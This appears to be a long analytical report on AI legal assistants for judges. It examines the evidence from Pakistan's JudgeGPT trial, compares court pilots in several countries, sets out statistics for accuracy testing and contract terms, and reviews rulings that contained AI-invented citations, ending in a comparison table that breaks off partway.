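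To check this result, Mehmood and colleagues compared districts before 2024 and found that those with many trained judges did not differ noticeably from the others in caseload or trend. When they randomly reassigned the treatment 1,000 times, the real estimate was far larger than nearly all the simulated ones. The estimate remained statistically significant after corrections for testing several outcomes, and it stayed positive when they left out any one region of the country. Judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload, so they were probably not just working more.

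### Doubts about the size of the effect

The narrow confidence interval is hard to trust, partly because the lottery did not fully determine a district's share of trained judges. The lottery chose which volunteers went first, but the share also depended on how many judges volunteered, which partly reflected local interest in AI. Districts with more interested judges may have been improving for other reasons, and the regression does not control for the number of volunteers. Another 492 early volunteers received the tool in September 2024, so they could account for some of the increase attributed to the first group.

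Case closures also rose unusually fast in 2024, when Pakistan's district courts closed almost 5 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023. Even if the estimate is right, the 487 trained judges account for only about 225,000 of the additional 1.65 million. Other causes produced most of the increase, and they would distort the estimate if they were stronger in districts with more trained judges, because the term for the year removes only the average rise of about 14,000 cases per district. There is only one year of data after the training, so it is unclear whether the pattern lasted.

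A more basic problem is that the paper's summary statistics list the share of trained judges with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. The error may be only in the table, but if the same values went into the regression, one district could account for the result. A value of 48 would correspond to about 443,000 additional cases, and one district does have an extreme total of 682,933 cases in a single year. The paper doesn't show whether this is the district with the value of 48.

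The test that leaves out one region at a time partly addresses this, because it would remove any such district along with its neighbors. Mehmood and colleagues also ran a version that uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share. The effect is still positive, but with all the controls included it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

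The size of the estimated effect is also hard to reconcile with how little judges used the tool. An average district has 20 judges, so the estimate implies that each trained judge closed 462 more cases in the year, or 38.5 more a month. That is an increase of a third over the 115 a month that judges reported before the trial. But judges with targeted training sent only a little over 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, which implies about two additional closed cases per prompt. An effect this large seems unlikely from a tool that judges used mainly to ask about the law and edit text, although a judge could reuse one good template in many orders or share it with colleagues.

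The court data also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, because the group that received JudgeGPT with general training started in February 2025, after the data end. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without targeted training. That is true of judges' use of the tool, but nobody has measured whether it is true of the number of cases closed.

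### Appeals as a measure of quality

Judges could close more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals. On average, there were 19.4 appeals per 1,000 closed cases. At median exposure, the estimated decrease is about 0.17 per 1,000, or less than 1 percent. The p-value is 0.082, and it rises to 0.464 after the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. There is therefore no sign that appeals increased, and only weak evidence that they decreased.

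An appeal shows that a party objected to a ruling and thought it worth challenging. It doesn't show that the ruling was wrong, and many wrong rulings are never appealed. Suppose that 1 percent of trained judges' rulings cited an invented case. In a district where a fifth of the judges are trained, that would be about 2 rulings in every 1,000. The appeal rate would rise from about 19 to 21 per 1,000 if the losing side always noticed and appealed, and would not change if nobody noticed.

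Finding such an error can require a lawyer to look up every citation. In Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026), the Pakistani barrister Salahuddin Ahmed describes doing this in an appeal against a district court ruling. He told the appeal judge that none of the precedents cited in the ruling existed and that the district judge had used AI to write it. The news report doesn't name the tool, so it is not evidence about JudgeGPT. The official statistics would not distinguish this case from any other appeal.

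The trial's figures also cover only appeals heard by other judges in the same district court. They exclude appeals to the High Courts and do not show how many rulings the appeal judges reversed. Reversals would be a better measure of error, but Mehmood and colleagues expect that it may take several years before there are enough reversals to study.

### The quality of the written judgments

When they registered the trial, Mehmood and colleagues planned to measure quality from judgments supplied by the Federal Judicial Academy, in random samples of 50 from before and after the training. Because Pakistan does not systematically digitize lower-court rulings, the judges instead submitted about 4,000 of their own judgments as part of the courses. They may have chosen their better work. This would not bias the comparison if every group chose in the same way, but judges who had just learned to polish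 text with AI may have chosen differently.

Software that detects AI writing flagged an average of 15 percent of the text in the control group's judgments, and 8.5 percentage points more in the later judgments of judges with targeted training. Length and readability did not change measurably. References to statutes and precedents fell by an estimated 2.9 per judgment from a control average of 7.4, but the standard error was 3.1, so the drop could easily be chance.

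Mehmood and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to compare pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the training and one from after, on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. The model rated the later judgment higher in about 59 percent of pairs from judges with targeted training and 42 percent of pairs from controls. If quality had not changed, the figure should be near 50 percent, apart from ties. So about half of the gap between the groups comes from the controls' later judgments being rated worse than their earlier ones.

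Two Pakistani lawyers graded 90 of the pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the AI grader 70.6 percent of the time and with each other 73.0 percent of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. The AI grader was therefore about as consistent with a lawyer as another lawyer was, though the lawyers often disagreed. When both lawyers preferred the same judgment, the AI grader agreed with them in 75.9 percent of pairs.

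This agreement doesn't rule out a preference for AI-written prose. The trained judges' later rulings contained more of it, so a grader that favors the style would give them higher marks even if the law in them was no better. The lawyers' own grades could settle this, but the paper doesn't report how often they preferred the later judgment in each group. The instructions also didn't include verifying citations, so a well-written judgment with an invented precedent could win.

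The result is also statistically weak. It covers only 259 judges, and a joint test of the two groups with the tool gives a p-value of 0.194. The comparison may depend on only about 16 controls. One table describes a subsample of 286 judges, of whom 16 were controls and 5 had the tool with general training. The paper labels them as judges who answered the later survey, but 1,070 judges did that. The table may instead describe the judges who supplied judgments, since their number is much closer to 286.

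According to the paper's ethics appendix, access without targeted training may lower the quality of opinions. The results don't support this, because the estimate for the group with access but no targeted training is positive and very imprecise.

Mehmood and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score judgments from 0 to 3 for language biased against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Neither score changed measurably. But the 95 percent confidence interval for gender bias doesn't rule out an increase of about 0.16 points, which is large relative to the controls' average of 0.26. The scores also measure only the wording of the judgments, so a biased outcome explained in neutral language could go undetected.

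### The estimated savings

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on running JudgeGPT saves the courts a net $38.50. They start with ten judges who each close 115 cases a month. With the tool, each judge would close an estimated 153.5 cases a month, so 7.5 judges, rounded up to eight, could do the same work. Employing two fewer judges would save $24,646 a year in salaries. Running the tool for eight judges costs $624 a year, which leaves a net saving of $24,022, or 38.5 times the cost. If the tool cost $20 per user each month instead of $6.50, the net saving would still be $11.80 per dollar.

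No court has saved this money. Pakistan's courts had about 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, so they are more likely to use any extra capacity to reduce the backlog than to cut posts, as the paper partly acknowledges. The $6.50 covers computing but not the staff who built the tool, collected the judgments and supported users. The calculation also omits the cost of the training that got judges to use the tool.

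The result also depends on the doubtful one-third gain in output per judge. With a 10 percent gain, the same method would give 9.1 judges, which rounds up to 10, so the saving would disappear. The low running cost is better established. Computing for the whole project cost about $64,000 over 27 months, so even a small real gain in output could justify it.

### The missing error rate

In the trial's 2024 registration, Mehmood and colleagues described JudgeGPT as "protected against plagiarism, hallucination, and providing false citations," especially in combination with the training. The published trial doesn't test this claim. It reports no hallucination rate, no count of false citations in the judgments, and no figures on how often judges opened the footnotes to check an answer. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify the tool's references, but the trial doesn't show whether they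 do.

The researchers probably have much of the data they would need. According to the registration, they would be able to examine both the judges' prompts and the tool's replies, and to match the text of rulings to those replies. For the published analysis, the model that sorted the conversations received only the prompts. Users had sent 377,721 prompts by May 2026.

Lawyers could estimate the tool's error rate by reading a random sample of its answers. If about 20 percent contained an error, a sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the rate to within 4 percentage points. Checking the citations in the roughly 4,000 judgments would then show how many false references judges missed and included in their rulings. If judges who took the lessons on verification caught more of the tool's errors than judges with general training did, that would be direct evidence that the lessons worked.

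## What courts' own pilots have tested and disclosed

Courts in South Korea, the United States, Vietnam and India already use AI legal assistants, and the British government has announced some for England's Crown Courts. News reports and official statements describe in some detail what these tools do, but no court or supplier appears to have published an error rate for any of them.

| Tool | Builder | Users | What it searches | Testing made public | How users report errors |
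|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's trial-support system | KT, Elbox and Konan Technology, for the courts | Judges and court staff nationwide | Supreme Court precedents, all judgments since 2013, statutes, commentaries | General statements, no results | The courts plan to collect users' opinions |
| Learned Hand (United States) | Learned Hand, a startup | Six judges in Los Angeles, court attorneys in Riverside, the Michigan Supreme Court | Case files that the court uploads, and case law | Los Angeles reports tests on decided motions, no results | No route described |
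| Vietnam's virtual assistant | Supreme People's Court and Viettel AI | Judges | Statutes, precedents, judgments and court guidance, then approved websites | Trial since 2022, no results | Judges comment on results and request missing material |
| LegRAA (India) | National Informatics Centre | Judges in a pilot | Past judgments | Pilot in progress, no results | No route described |

### South Korea's trial-support system

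South Korea's National Court Administration opened its system to judges and court staff on February 12, 2026, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported. The system searches precedents, statutes, court rules, official interpretations, practice manuals and commentaries. The collection includes every judgment since 2013, according to SBS News, and the system can use a new judgment as soon as a court registers it. It lists the sources next to each answer, with summaries and links to the full text.

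A consortium of private companies built the platform, which the courts call their own because it runs on their internal infrastructure without outside AI services. According to Dong-Ilbo's *Elbox Successfully Completes Phase 1 of the Supreme Court's Trial-Support AI Project* (2026), the consortium consists of the telecom company KT, the legal technology company Elbox and the software company Konan Technology, and it will develop the platform in four phases through 2029. Security rules kept the companies from using a large language model, so they combined RAG with a small language model on a closed network. In the second phase, the platform would summarize complaints and briefs and identify the issues in a case. In later phases, it would check draft judgments for logical and grammatical errors.

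Elbox also sets the criteria for evaluating the AI model. One of its managers told Dong-A Ilbo that the team had improved the system by repeatedly forming hypotheses and checking them against numbers. So the project has some measurements, but the public has not seen them. A company that helps build a system has an interest in criteria the system can meet, so the courts have good reason to have someone else run the final test.

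A court official told Seoul Shinmun that some answers may be inaccurate or incomplete, and that the final judgment and responsibility rest with the user. Judges therefore know to check the answers, but not how often to expect a mistake. They would need a different checking routine if one answer in five were wrong than if one in a hundred were.

Judges' accounts of the tool's accuracy are anecdotal and mixed. In April 2026, a judge at a district court in the Seoul area told the news agency Newspim (2026) that ChatGPT had often supplied case numbers that did not exist, while the court's system did not seem to hallucinate as much. Seven months later, a civil judge at the Seoul Central District Court said in Edaily's *One Irrelevant Precedent After Another* (2026) that the system quite often produced irrelevant results and was useful only for reference. The article also includes a comment comparing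 the tool to a web portal's search engine.

Both judges could be right, since retrieval makes invented cases less likely but can still return real cases about a different legal point. The model's small size may add to the problem. A legal professional told Newspim that small models can process only a limited amount of text at once, which leaves less room for a long judgment or many retrieved passages.

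Neither remark is a measurement. The judge who preferred the court's system did not say how many questions it had answered or whether ChatGPT was searching the web. To test the comparison, the courts could ask both tools the same 200 questions and have lawyers grade the answers without knowing which tool wrote them. They would need to count invented cases and irrelevant cases separately, because the tools may make different kinds of errors.

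Another concern is keeping the collection current. A second Edaily article, *Trust Is Vital for the Judiciary's AI* (2026), quotes the view that a legal AI service needs a live data connection to keep up with amended statutes and new precedents. The system's link to the courts' register supplies new judgments but not amended statutes, which come from the legislature.

In October 2026, the project drew criticism in parliament over money and privacy. iNews24's *Courts Budgeted 10.8 Billion Won for AI and Spent None* (2026) reports figures obtained by the lawmaker Kim Dong-a. The four-year contract with the consortium is worth about 14.5 billion won, or roughly $10 million. The courts budgeted 4.24 billion won for the system in 2026 and had spent none of it by September. But in the first half of the year they spent about 3.9 billion won left over from 2025, so work was continuing. The other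 6.58 billion won of the 10.8 billion in the headline was for a separate sentencing tool, which still had no supplier.

The privacy criticism is more serious. The project plan covers preparing 7.24 million case records, including judgments, complaints and briefs, for AI search and training. It also includes a function that extracts people's addresses and contact details from case files. The National Court Administration did no separate privacy assessment, on the grounds that a 2022 assessment of its electronic litigation system had found no problems. Kim's office argues that the courts' own rules require a new assessment of whatever has changed since. It also criticizes a lack of openness about how the data will be handled and destroyed after the project. Running the model on a closed network protects the records from outsiders, but it doesn't determine which court employees may search them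 or for what purpose.

### Learned Hand in American courts

Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, started the company Learned Hand in 2024. Its tool summarizes motions, does legal research and drafts rulings, and it can match a judge's style using samples of their writing. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the news site CalMatters. Klapper says courts in ten states use it.

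A pilot for six civil judges in Los Angeles County began in February 2026 under a contract that costs about $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement, and its civil and probate attorneys mainly use the tool to draft research memos for judges. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that the Michigan Supreme Court has used it since summer 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. An error there could be hard to correct because no higher state court can review the decision.

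Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilots. Klapper says in a Business Wire press release that the Los Angeles court put the company through "a rigorous evaluation." Court officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether the tool can safely expand to criminal and family cases. Without the questions, criteria or results, outsiders can't tell how rigorous the evaluation was.

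The product's main safeguard is a feature called Deep Verify. Klapper told the Los Angeles Times that it checks every sentence of a draft order to ensure that the facts match the cited case law, and judges can open the sources through links. Deep Verify's detection and false-alarm rates are not public. A court that relies on it needs both rates and a separate test for missing authorities.

A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court told CalMatters that the testing uses motions judges have already decided, and that the court is months or even years away from using such a tool. But the contract also allows tests on live cases. The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling, a rule that would matter only if they used the tool on live cases. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know about the testing.

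It is sensible for courts to start by testing an AI tool on motions they have already decided, because a mistake harms nobody and the court has a ruling to compare with the tool's draft. But agreement with that ruling is a weak measure of accuracy. A draft can reach the same result while citing a source that doesn't support its claim, and when the draft and the ruling disagree, the ruling may be wrong. An expert still has to grade the draft against the law.

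Mandatory review may also not be fully independent of the AI draft. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, and a judge outside the pilot told the Los Angeles Times that a draft could influence judges who have not yet formed their own view. The court could measure this effect by giving the decided motions to judges who have not seen them, showing the AI draft to a random half of those judges, and comparing the two groups' rulings on the motions where the draft was wrong.

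The contract already provides for possible use in criminal cases, on motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after a conviction. It would also permit use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court says it has no plans to use the tool on these petitions, and Klapper told CalMatters that a tool for them would need its own evaluation for bias. Accuracy in criminal cases would also need a separate evaluation, since good results on civil motions are a poor guide to how well the tool handles the law on police searches.

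The Los Angeles court has worked with Worledge and colleagues on a published evaluation before, their study of default judgments. About a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered CalMatters' records requests use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Magesh and colleagues have published error rates for 2024 products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

### Vietnam, India and England

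Vietnam's Supreme People's Court and Viettel AI, part of the state-owned telecom group Viettel, have been testing a virtual assistant for judges since 2022. In 2026, the court built it into a new case management platform, according to Dân trí's *Court Virtual Assistant Brings Digital Transformation into Judges' Daily Work*. Judges ask questions in everyday language and receive statutes, guidance, precedents and similar legal situations, with citations. They can also look up hearing dates and the progress of their cases. The tool searches the court's own collection first, then official websites the court has designated. The court doesn't control the content of those websites, so a test should report errors from them separately from errors from the court's collection.

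Of the four tools in use, Vietnam's gives judges the clearest way to report errors. They can comment on search results, request missing material and contribute legal situations from their own work. The court also requires them to check the tool's information and study the case file themselves. Contributed situations need review before they enter the collection, because one judge's mistake could otherwise reach every colleague who asks a similar question.

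Developers can use error reports to fix particular mistakes, but not to measure how often a tool is wrong. Suppose a tool gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. If judges notice 200 of the wrong answers and report 50, the error rate calculated from the reports is 0.5 percent, while the true rate is 5 percent. Judges will rarely report omissions.

India's Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA) was still in pilot testing at the end of July 2026, according to a minister's reply to parliament reported in IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). The National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency, developed it. The tool helps judges search past judgments and analyze legal documents, according to Tech Observer. The government has set aside 535.7 million rupees, roughly $6 million, for AI and other new technology in the courts. The Supreme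 Court and the High Courts set their own policies for using such tools, so each could set its own standard of accuracy.

The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, gives more detail about the testing of another tool, which flags defects in documents that lawyers file electronically with the Supreme Court. A limited group of lawyers has access to test it and give feedback. Filing defects are easier to check than legal research because court staff can compare each document with a list of formal requirements.

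In June 2026, David Lammy, as deputy prime minister, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Courts in England and AI tools for judges, with the aim of reducing record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). Crown Court judges direct juries on the law in serious criminal cases, so an assistant's error could end up in those directions and lead to an appeal. A shorter backlog would not show that the assistants are accurate, so the courts would have to measure accuracy separately, ideally alongside the error rate of research done without AI.

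Courts elsewhere use AI for many tasks, and accuracy figures for one task don't apply to another. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026), an article about Brazil, China and the United States rather than the Pakistani tool of the same name, divides such systems into those for core judicial work, court management and contact with the public. A program that sorts incoming cases by subject might be right 95 percent of the time, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often a research assistant misstates a holding. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) collects information on court technology in a resource center, which it used for its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026). A collection like this would be a good place for courts to publish test results in a common format.

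### What an acceptance test needs

In *Responsible by design*, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) advises American courts to test AI tools thoroughly before and after launch, and says the acceptable error rate depends on the use and the audience. Its advice concerns tools for the public, but it applies equally to tools for judges. For example, a court might accept more errors in a first list of cases to read than in a draft ruling.

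Test questions should come from judges' real work, in the judges' own words. The SBS News report on the Korean system gives two examples: how civil proceedings are suspended, and whether a court should dismiss a fraud charge that does not state the amount and date of the gain. A judge could answer the first from a textbook but would need the right precedent for the second. A test made up mostly of questions like the first would make the tool look better than judges would find it. Once a pilot has begun, the court can remove names and other private details from the logged questions and draw a random sample for testing.

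Before anyone sees the tool's output, legal experts should write a reference answer to each question and list the controlling authorities. Without these, graders are likely to miss omissions. Reference answers can be wrong, and if graders correct one during the test, they need to regrade every tool's answers against the new version.

Grading should be blind, so that graders don't know who or what wrote an answer. The court can mix the tool's answers with answers by its own research attorneys, all in the same format. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, by Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, used a blinded, paired comparison for long answers to the exam that Indian lawyers take to practice before the Supreme Court as Advocates-on-Record. In a paired design, graders compare two answers to the same question, so a difference in scores can't come from one side having easier questions. Including the attorneys'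 answers also lets the court compare the tool's error rate with theirs, which is the relevant comparison if the tool would take over part of their work.

Courts should report pilot results separately for each area of law and each kind of error. Suppose a tool makes 5 errors in 250 civil answers and 10 errors in 50 criminal answers. Its overall error rate is 5 percent, but the rate is 2 percent for civil answers and 20 percent for criminal ones. A wrong page number should also count less than a wrong conclusion, because a judge can correct a page number in a minute.

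### How many answers to test

A small test proves little, even if the tool makes no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 95 percent confidence, the highest rate still consistent with a clean test is the one for which this chance equals 5 percent:

$$
(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
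$$

By a statistical approximation called the rule of three, an assistant that gives 100 answers without an error could still have a true error rate of about 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 answers without an error.

Most tests will find some errors. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, the observed rate *p̂* is 5 percent, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible true rates:

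$$
\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}
$$

At 95 percent confidence (*z* = 1.96), the range is 2.7 to 9.0 percent, so a court that expects 1 wrong answer in 20 could be getting almost 1 in 11.

The next table shows how many answers a court must test to be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below a limit, depending on how many errors it allows in the test. The court must choose a row before the test starts, because a supplier that could keep adding answers until it passed would have several chances to pass by luck.

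| Errors allowed | Answers needed to show a rate below 5% | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

The smallest test takes little work, but good tools often fail it. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, has only a 22 percent chance of answering 299 questions without an error. It has a 52 percent chance of making at most 4 errors in 913 answers.

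Reporting results separately for each area of law requires many more questions. If a court divides 300 questions equally among six areas, each area has 50, and even if the court finds no errors in an area, the true error rate there could be as high as 5.8 percent. The court would need at least 1,794 answers to show that the rate is below 1 percent in all six areas. Showing that it is below 5 percent in each would take 354, a more realistic number for a first test.

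These calculations account only for chance in which questions the test includes. They assume the questions are independent, but ten versions of the same bail question provide little more information than one. They also assume perfect grading. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, a second grader disagreed with about one label in seven. With that much disagreement, a test of any size can't credibly show an error rate below 1 percent unless the graders discuss and settle the disputed answers.

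Expert time is the main cost of testing. Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate for their own test works out to 30 to 60 minutes per question, so 300 questions would take 150 to 300 hours, or $22,500 to $45,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. That would add 7 to 14 percent to the cost of the Los Angeles contract, but it is at least twice the value of Riverside's agreement. Both courts apply California law and use the same product, so they could share one test.

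### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the versions of the model, instructions and database that were tested. Learned Hand uses models from three companies, and each company can release a new version at any time. South Korea's collection changes whenever a court registers a judgment. New judgments can push an old controlling one out of the top results. With BM25, they also change how rare each search term is, and therefore how every passage is ranked.

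Nobody can run a full test after every new judgment. A court could instead automatically repeat a fixed set of questions, perhaps every week, to check whether the tool still retrieves the controlling authority for each one. Experts would grade the tool's answers only after a new model, revised instructions or a large addition to the database.

Repeating the same questions also makes a change easier to detect. Suppose the old version got 10 of 200 answers wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong. If the two versions answered different questions, a gap at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time even if the update had made no real difference. When both versions answer the same questions, the court can look only at the answers that changed. If the update corrected 2 errors and introduced 12, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3 percent of the time.

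But a supplier who knows the questions can tune the product to them. To prevent this, the court can keep the reference answers to itself and replace some of the questions each time.

### Accuracy terms in contracts

A court has the most influence over testing before it signs the contract. Afterward, a supplier may resist outside testing, as Thomson Reuters did with Magesh and colleagues. The contract can give the court the right to test the product, have outside researchers test it, and publish the results.

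The contract also has to define what counts as an error, because "95 percent accuracy" could refer to single claims or to whole answers. On the GDPR questions from Das and colleagues, BM25 with GPT-5 would meet a 95 percent standard for claims but clearly fail one for answers. The standard for answers is more useful to a judge who reads whole answers, with a separate, stricter limit on wrong conclusions.

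The pass mark should also allow for chance. To show that fewer than 5 percent of a tool's answers are wrong, a test of 200 answers can include at most 4 errors, even though 5 percent of 200 is 10. A tool with a true error rate of 2 percent would pass this test only 63 percent of the time, so its supplier would have reason to ask for a larger test. Both sides can agree on the number of questions in advance.

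Court projects often proceed in stages, and courts can make each stage depend on a test. South Korea's contract has four phases, so the courts could have tied payment for each phase to results from an independent evaluator. The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to try the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. The court could require the tool to pass a separate test in each division, using that division's own questions, before any judge there uses it on a live case.

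After launch, the court needs advance notice of model changes and the right to go back to the previous version if a retest fails. It also needs logs of questions, retrieved passages and answers so it can draw random samples and find out whether the retriever or the model caused an error. Because the logged questions can reveal how judges are thinking about pending cases, the contract should give the court control of the logs and set a date for deleting them.

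## Cases in which judges issued rulings containing AI errors

No court has published an error rate for its own AI assistant, so the public knows about AI errors in rulings mostly from cases in which someone noticed one. Judges and courts have written enough about five rulings, three American and two Indian, to show roughly how the errors got in and who found them.

### Two American federal rulings withdrawn in July 2025

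*In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation* is a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company, heard in federal court in New Jersey. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals's office issued an opinion that let the suit continue. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court on July 22 about three kinds of error, which Senator Charles Grassley (2025) later listed in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they were not alleged to have made. It also quoted passages that do not appear in the decisions it cited, and stated that other courts had denied motions to dismiss that those courts had granted.

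Judge Neals (2025) withdrew the opinion the next day and explained the episode that October. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Chambers policy banned this, but at the time Neals had announced the ban only orally. Drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results law clerks verify. This draft went onto the docket, the court's public record of the case, before any of this.

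Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued the second ruling, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, on July 20, 2025, temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programs in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law, made factual claims the record did not support, and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order on July 23. Judge Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, to compile public information from the docket. Here too, an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review.

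Neither judge explains how an unreviewed draft was published, or says whether the judge had read it. The review might not have caught every error anyway. None of the errors on the two lists is an invented case, so looking up the case names would not have revealed them. A reviewer would have had to check the drafts against the cited decisions, the shareholders' complaint, the statute and the list of parties.

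Neals issued a new opinion on August 19, which again let the suit continue. A footnote acknowledges that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion," but does not mention the errors or the AI. Grassley, who chairs the committee that oversees the federal courts, incorrectly complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Wingate had at first described the mistakes in the Mississippi order as "clerical." Both judges confirmed the use of AI only in October, after Grassley had asked them about it.

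Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* (2025) reports that shareholders suing Outlook Therapeutics had meanwhile cited the CorMedix opinion to support their own claim, and Outlook's lawyers had to warn the judge in that case about its errors. The opinion would also have been searchable for 23 days in a system like South Korea's, which adds judgments as soon as courts register them.

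### Two Indian rulings based on the court's own research

In August 2025, a trial judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, cited four nonexistent precedents in a property dispute. The court had sent an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects property on a court's behalf, to identify the land. The defendants asked the judge to strike out the commissioner's report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs. The judge refused, relying on the four precedents.

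The defendants took the order to the state's High Court and said they could not find the cases by name or number. On September 26, the High Court asked the trial judge for an explanation. The judge reported using an AI tool for the first time and believing the references it displayed were genuine. The judge searched law journals and official databases for them only after the High Court's request, and found none of them. The High Court's order does not name the tool.

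Justice Tilhari of the High Court upheld the ruling in January 2026, reasoning that non-existent citations are not grounds for setting aside an order if the judge applied the correct law correctly. But on February 27, the Supreme Court of India declared in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) that a decision based on fake judgments is misconduct rather than an error in decision-making. It also told the trial court not to rely on the commissioner's report until the Supreme Court had heard the case.

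The same two Supreme Court justices decided the second case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), on July 2. In August 2024, an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai had relied on six precedents to open proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. A director of the company appealed, and in September 2025 an appeal tribunal dismissed the appeal and repeated the six citations. The director's lawyer then told the Supreme Court that the precedents were fake.

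The justices looked up each of the tribunal's six citations. Three were to judgments that do not exist. Two gave correct references to real judgments, but the paragraphs that the tribunal quoted are not in them. The sixth combined a real reference number with the wrong case name and another invented paragraph. Searching for the reference numbers would have exposed only the three nonexistent judgments, and someone would have had to open the other judgments to find the rest of the errors.

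The bank filed an affidavit stating that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them in its own research. This is the closest any of the five comes to an error from a court's own tool, but nobody has identified what the tribunal used, and it could have been a public chatbot. The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' rulings and declared that such a decision is no decision at all, whether or not the fake material affected the result, which is the opposite of Tilhari's test. The court took no view on whether the company owed the money.

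On April 22, 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties choose, so the case provides little evidence about court procedures, but it involved the same failure to check citations before signing.

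### False cases copied from the parties' papers

American trial judges often ask one side's lawyer to draft the order, then sign it. In a Georgia divorce case, a wife asked a court to reopen the divorce because her husband had notified her only by publishing a notice. The court refused in an order that cited two non-existent cases. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, observed that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. None of the seven citations in that filing seems to be real.

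The wife pointed out the two false cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this and filed a brief with 15 citations, seven to cases that do not exist and four to real cases on unrelated subjects. Watkins suspected generative AI but made no finding on who or what had put the false cases into the order.

The appeal court vacated the order on June 30, 2025, and sent the case back for a new hearing. Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that a trial court followed the law when they have no transcript of the hearing, as was the case here. Watkins held that the two false cases rebutted that presumption. The Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024) had allowed the appeal to proceed on July 18, 2024, so the order had stood for more than eleven months before it was vacated.

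At least two similar cases followed in 2026. In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the plaintiffs' lawyer drafted an order containing a hallucinated authority, and another Georgia trial court signed it (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*). In May, a California appeal court reversed a judgment because the judge had relied on a fictitious case submitted by a lawyer (Reason, *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*). *Payne v. State* is probably a third case. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order the same month, and Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as the source of two fabricated and two misrepresented cases.

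A legal assistant for judges would not automatically prevent this kind of error. A tool that summarizes motions, as Learned Hand's does, works from the same filings and could repeat a false citation in its summary. The court would have to check the parties' citations as well as the tool's own.

### How the five rulings compare

The last column counts from the date of the ruling to the date when a court withdrew it, replaced it or set it aside.

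| Ruling | Source of the error | Failed check | Who noticed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix, New Jersey | Intern using ChatGPT | Chambers skipped its review | Defendants' lawyers | 23 days |
| Jackson Federation of Teachers, Mississippi | Law clerk using Perplexity | Chambers skipped its review | State's lawyers | 3 days |
| Property dispute, Vijayawada | Judge using an unnamed AI tool | Judge did not look up the cases | Defendants | None by February 2026, when the Supreme Court suspended use of the commissioner's report |
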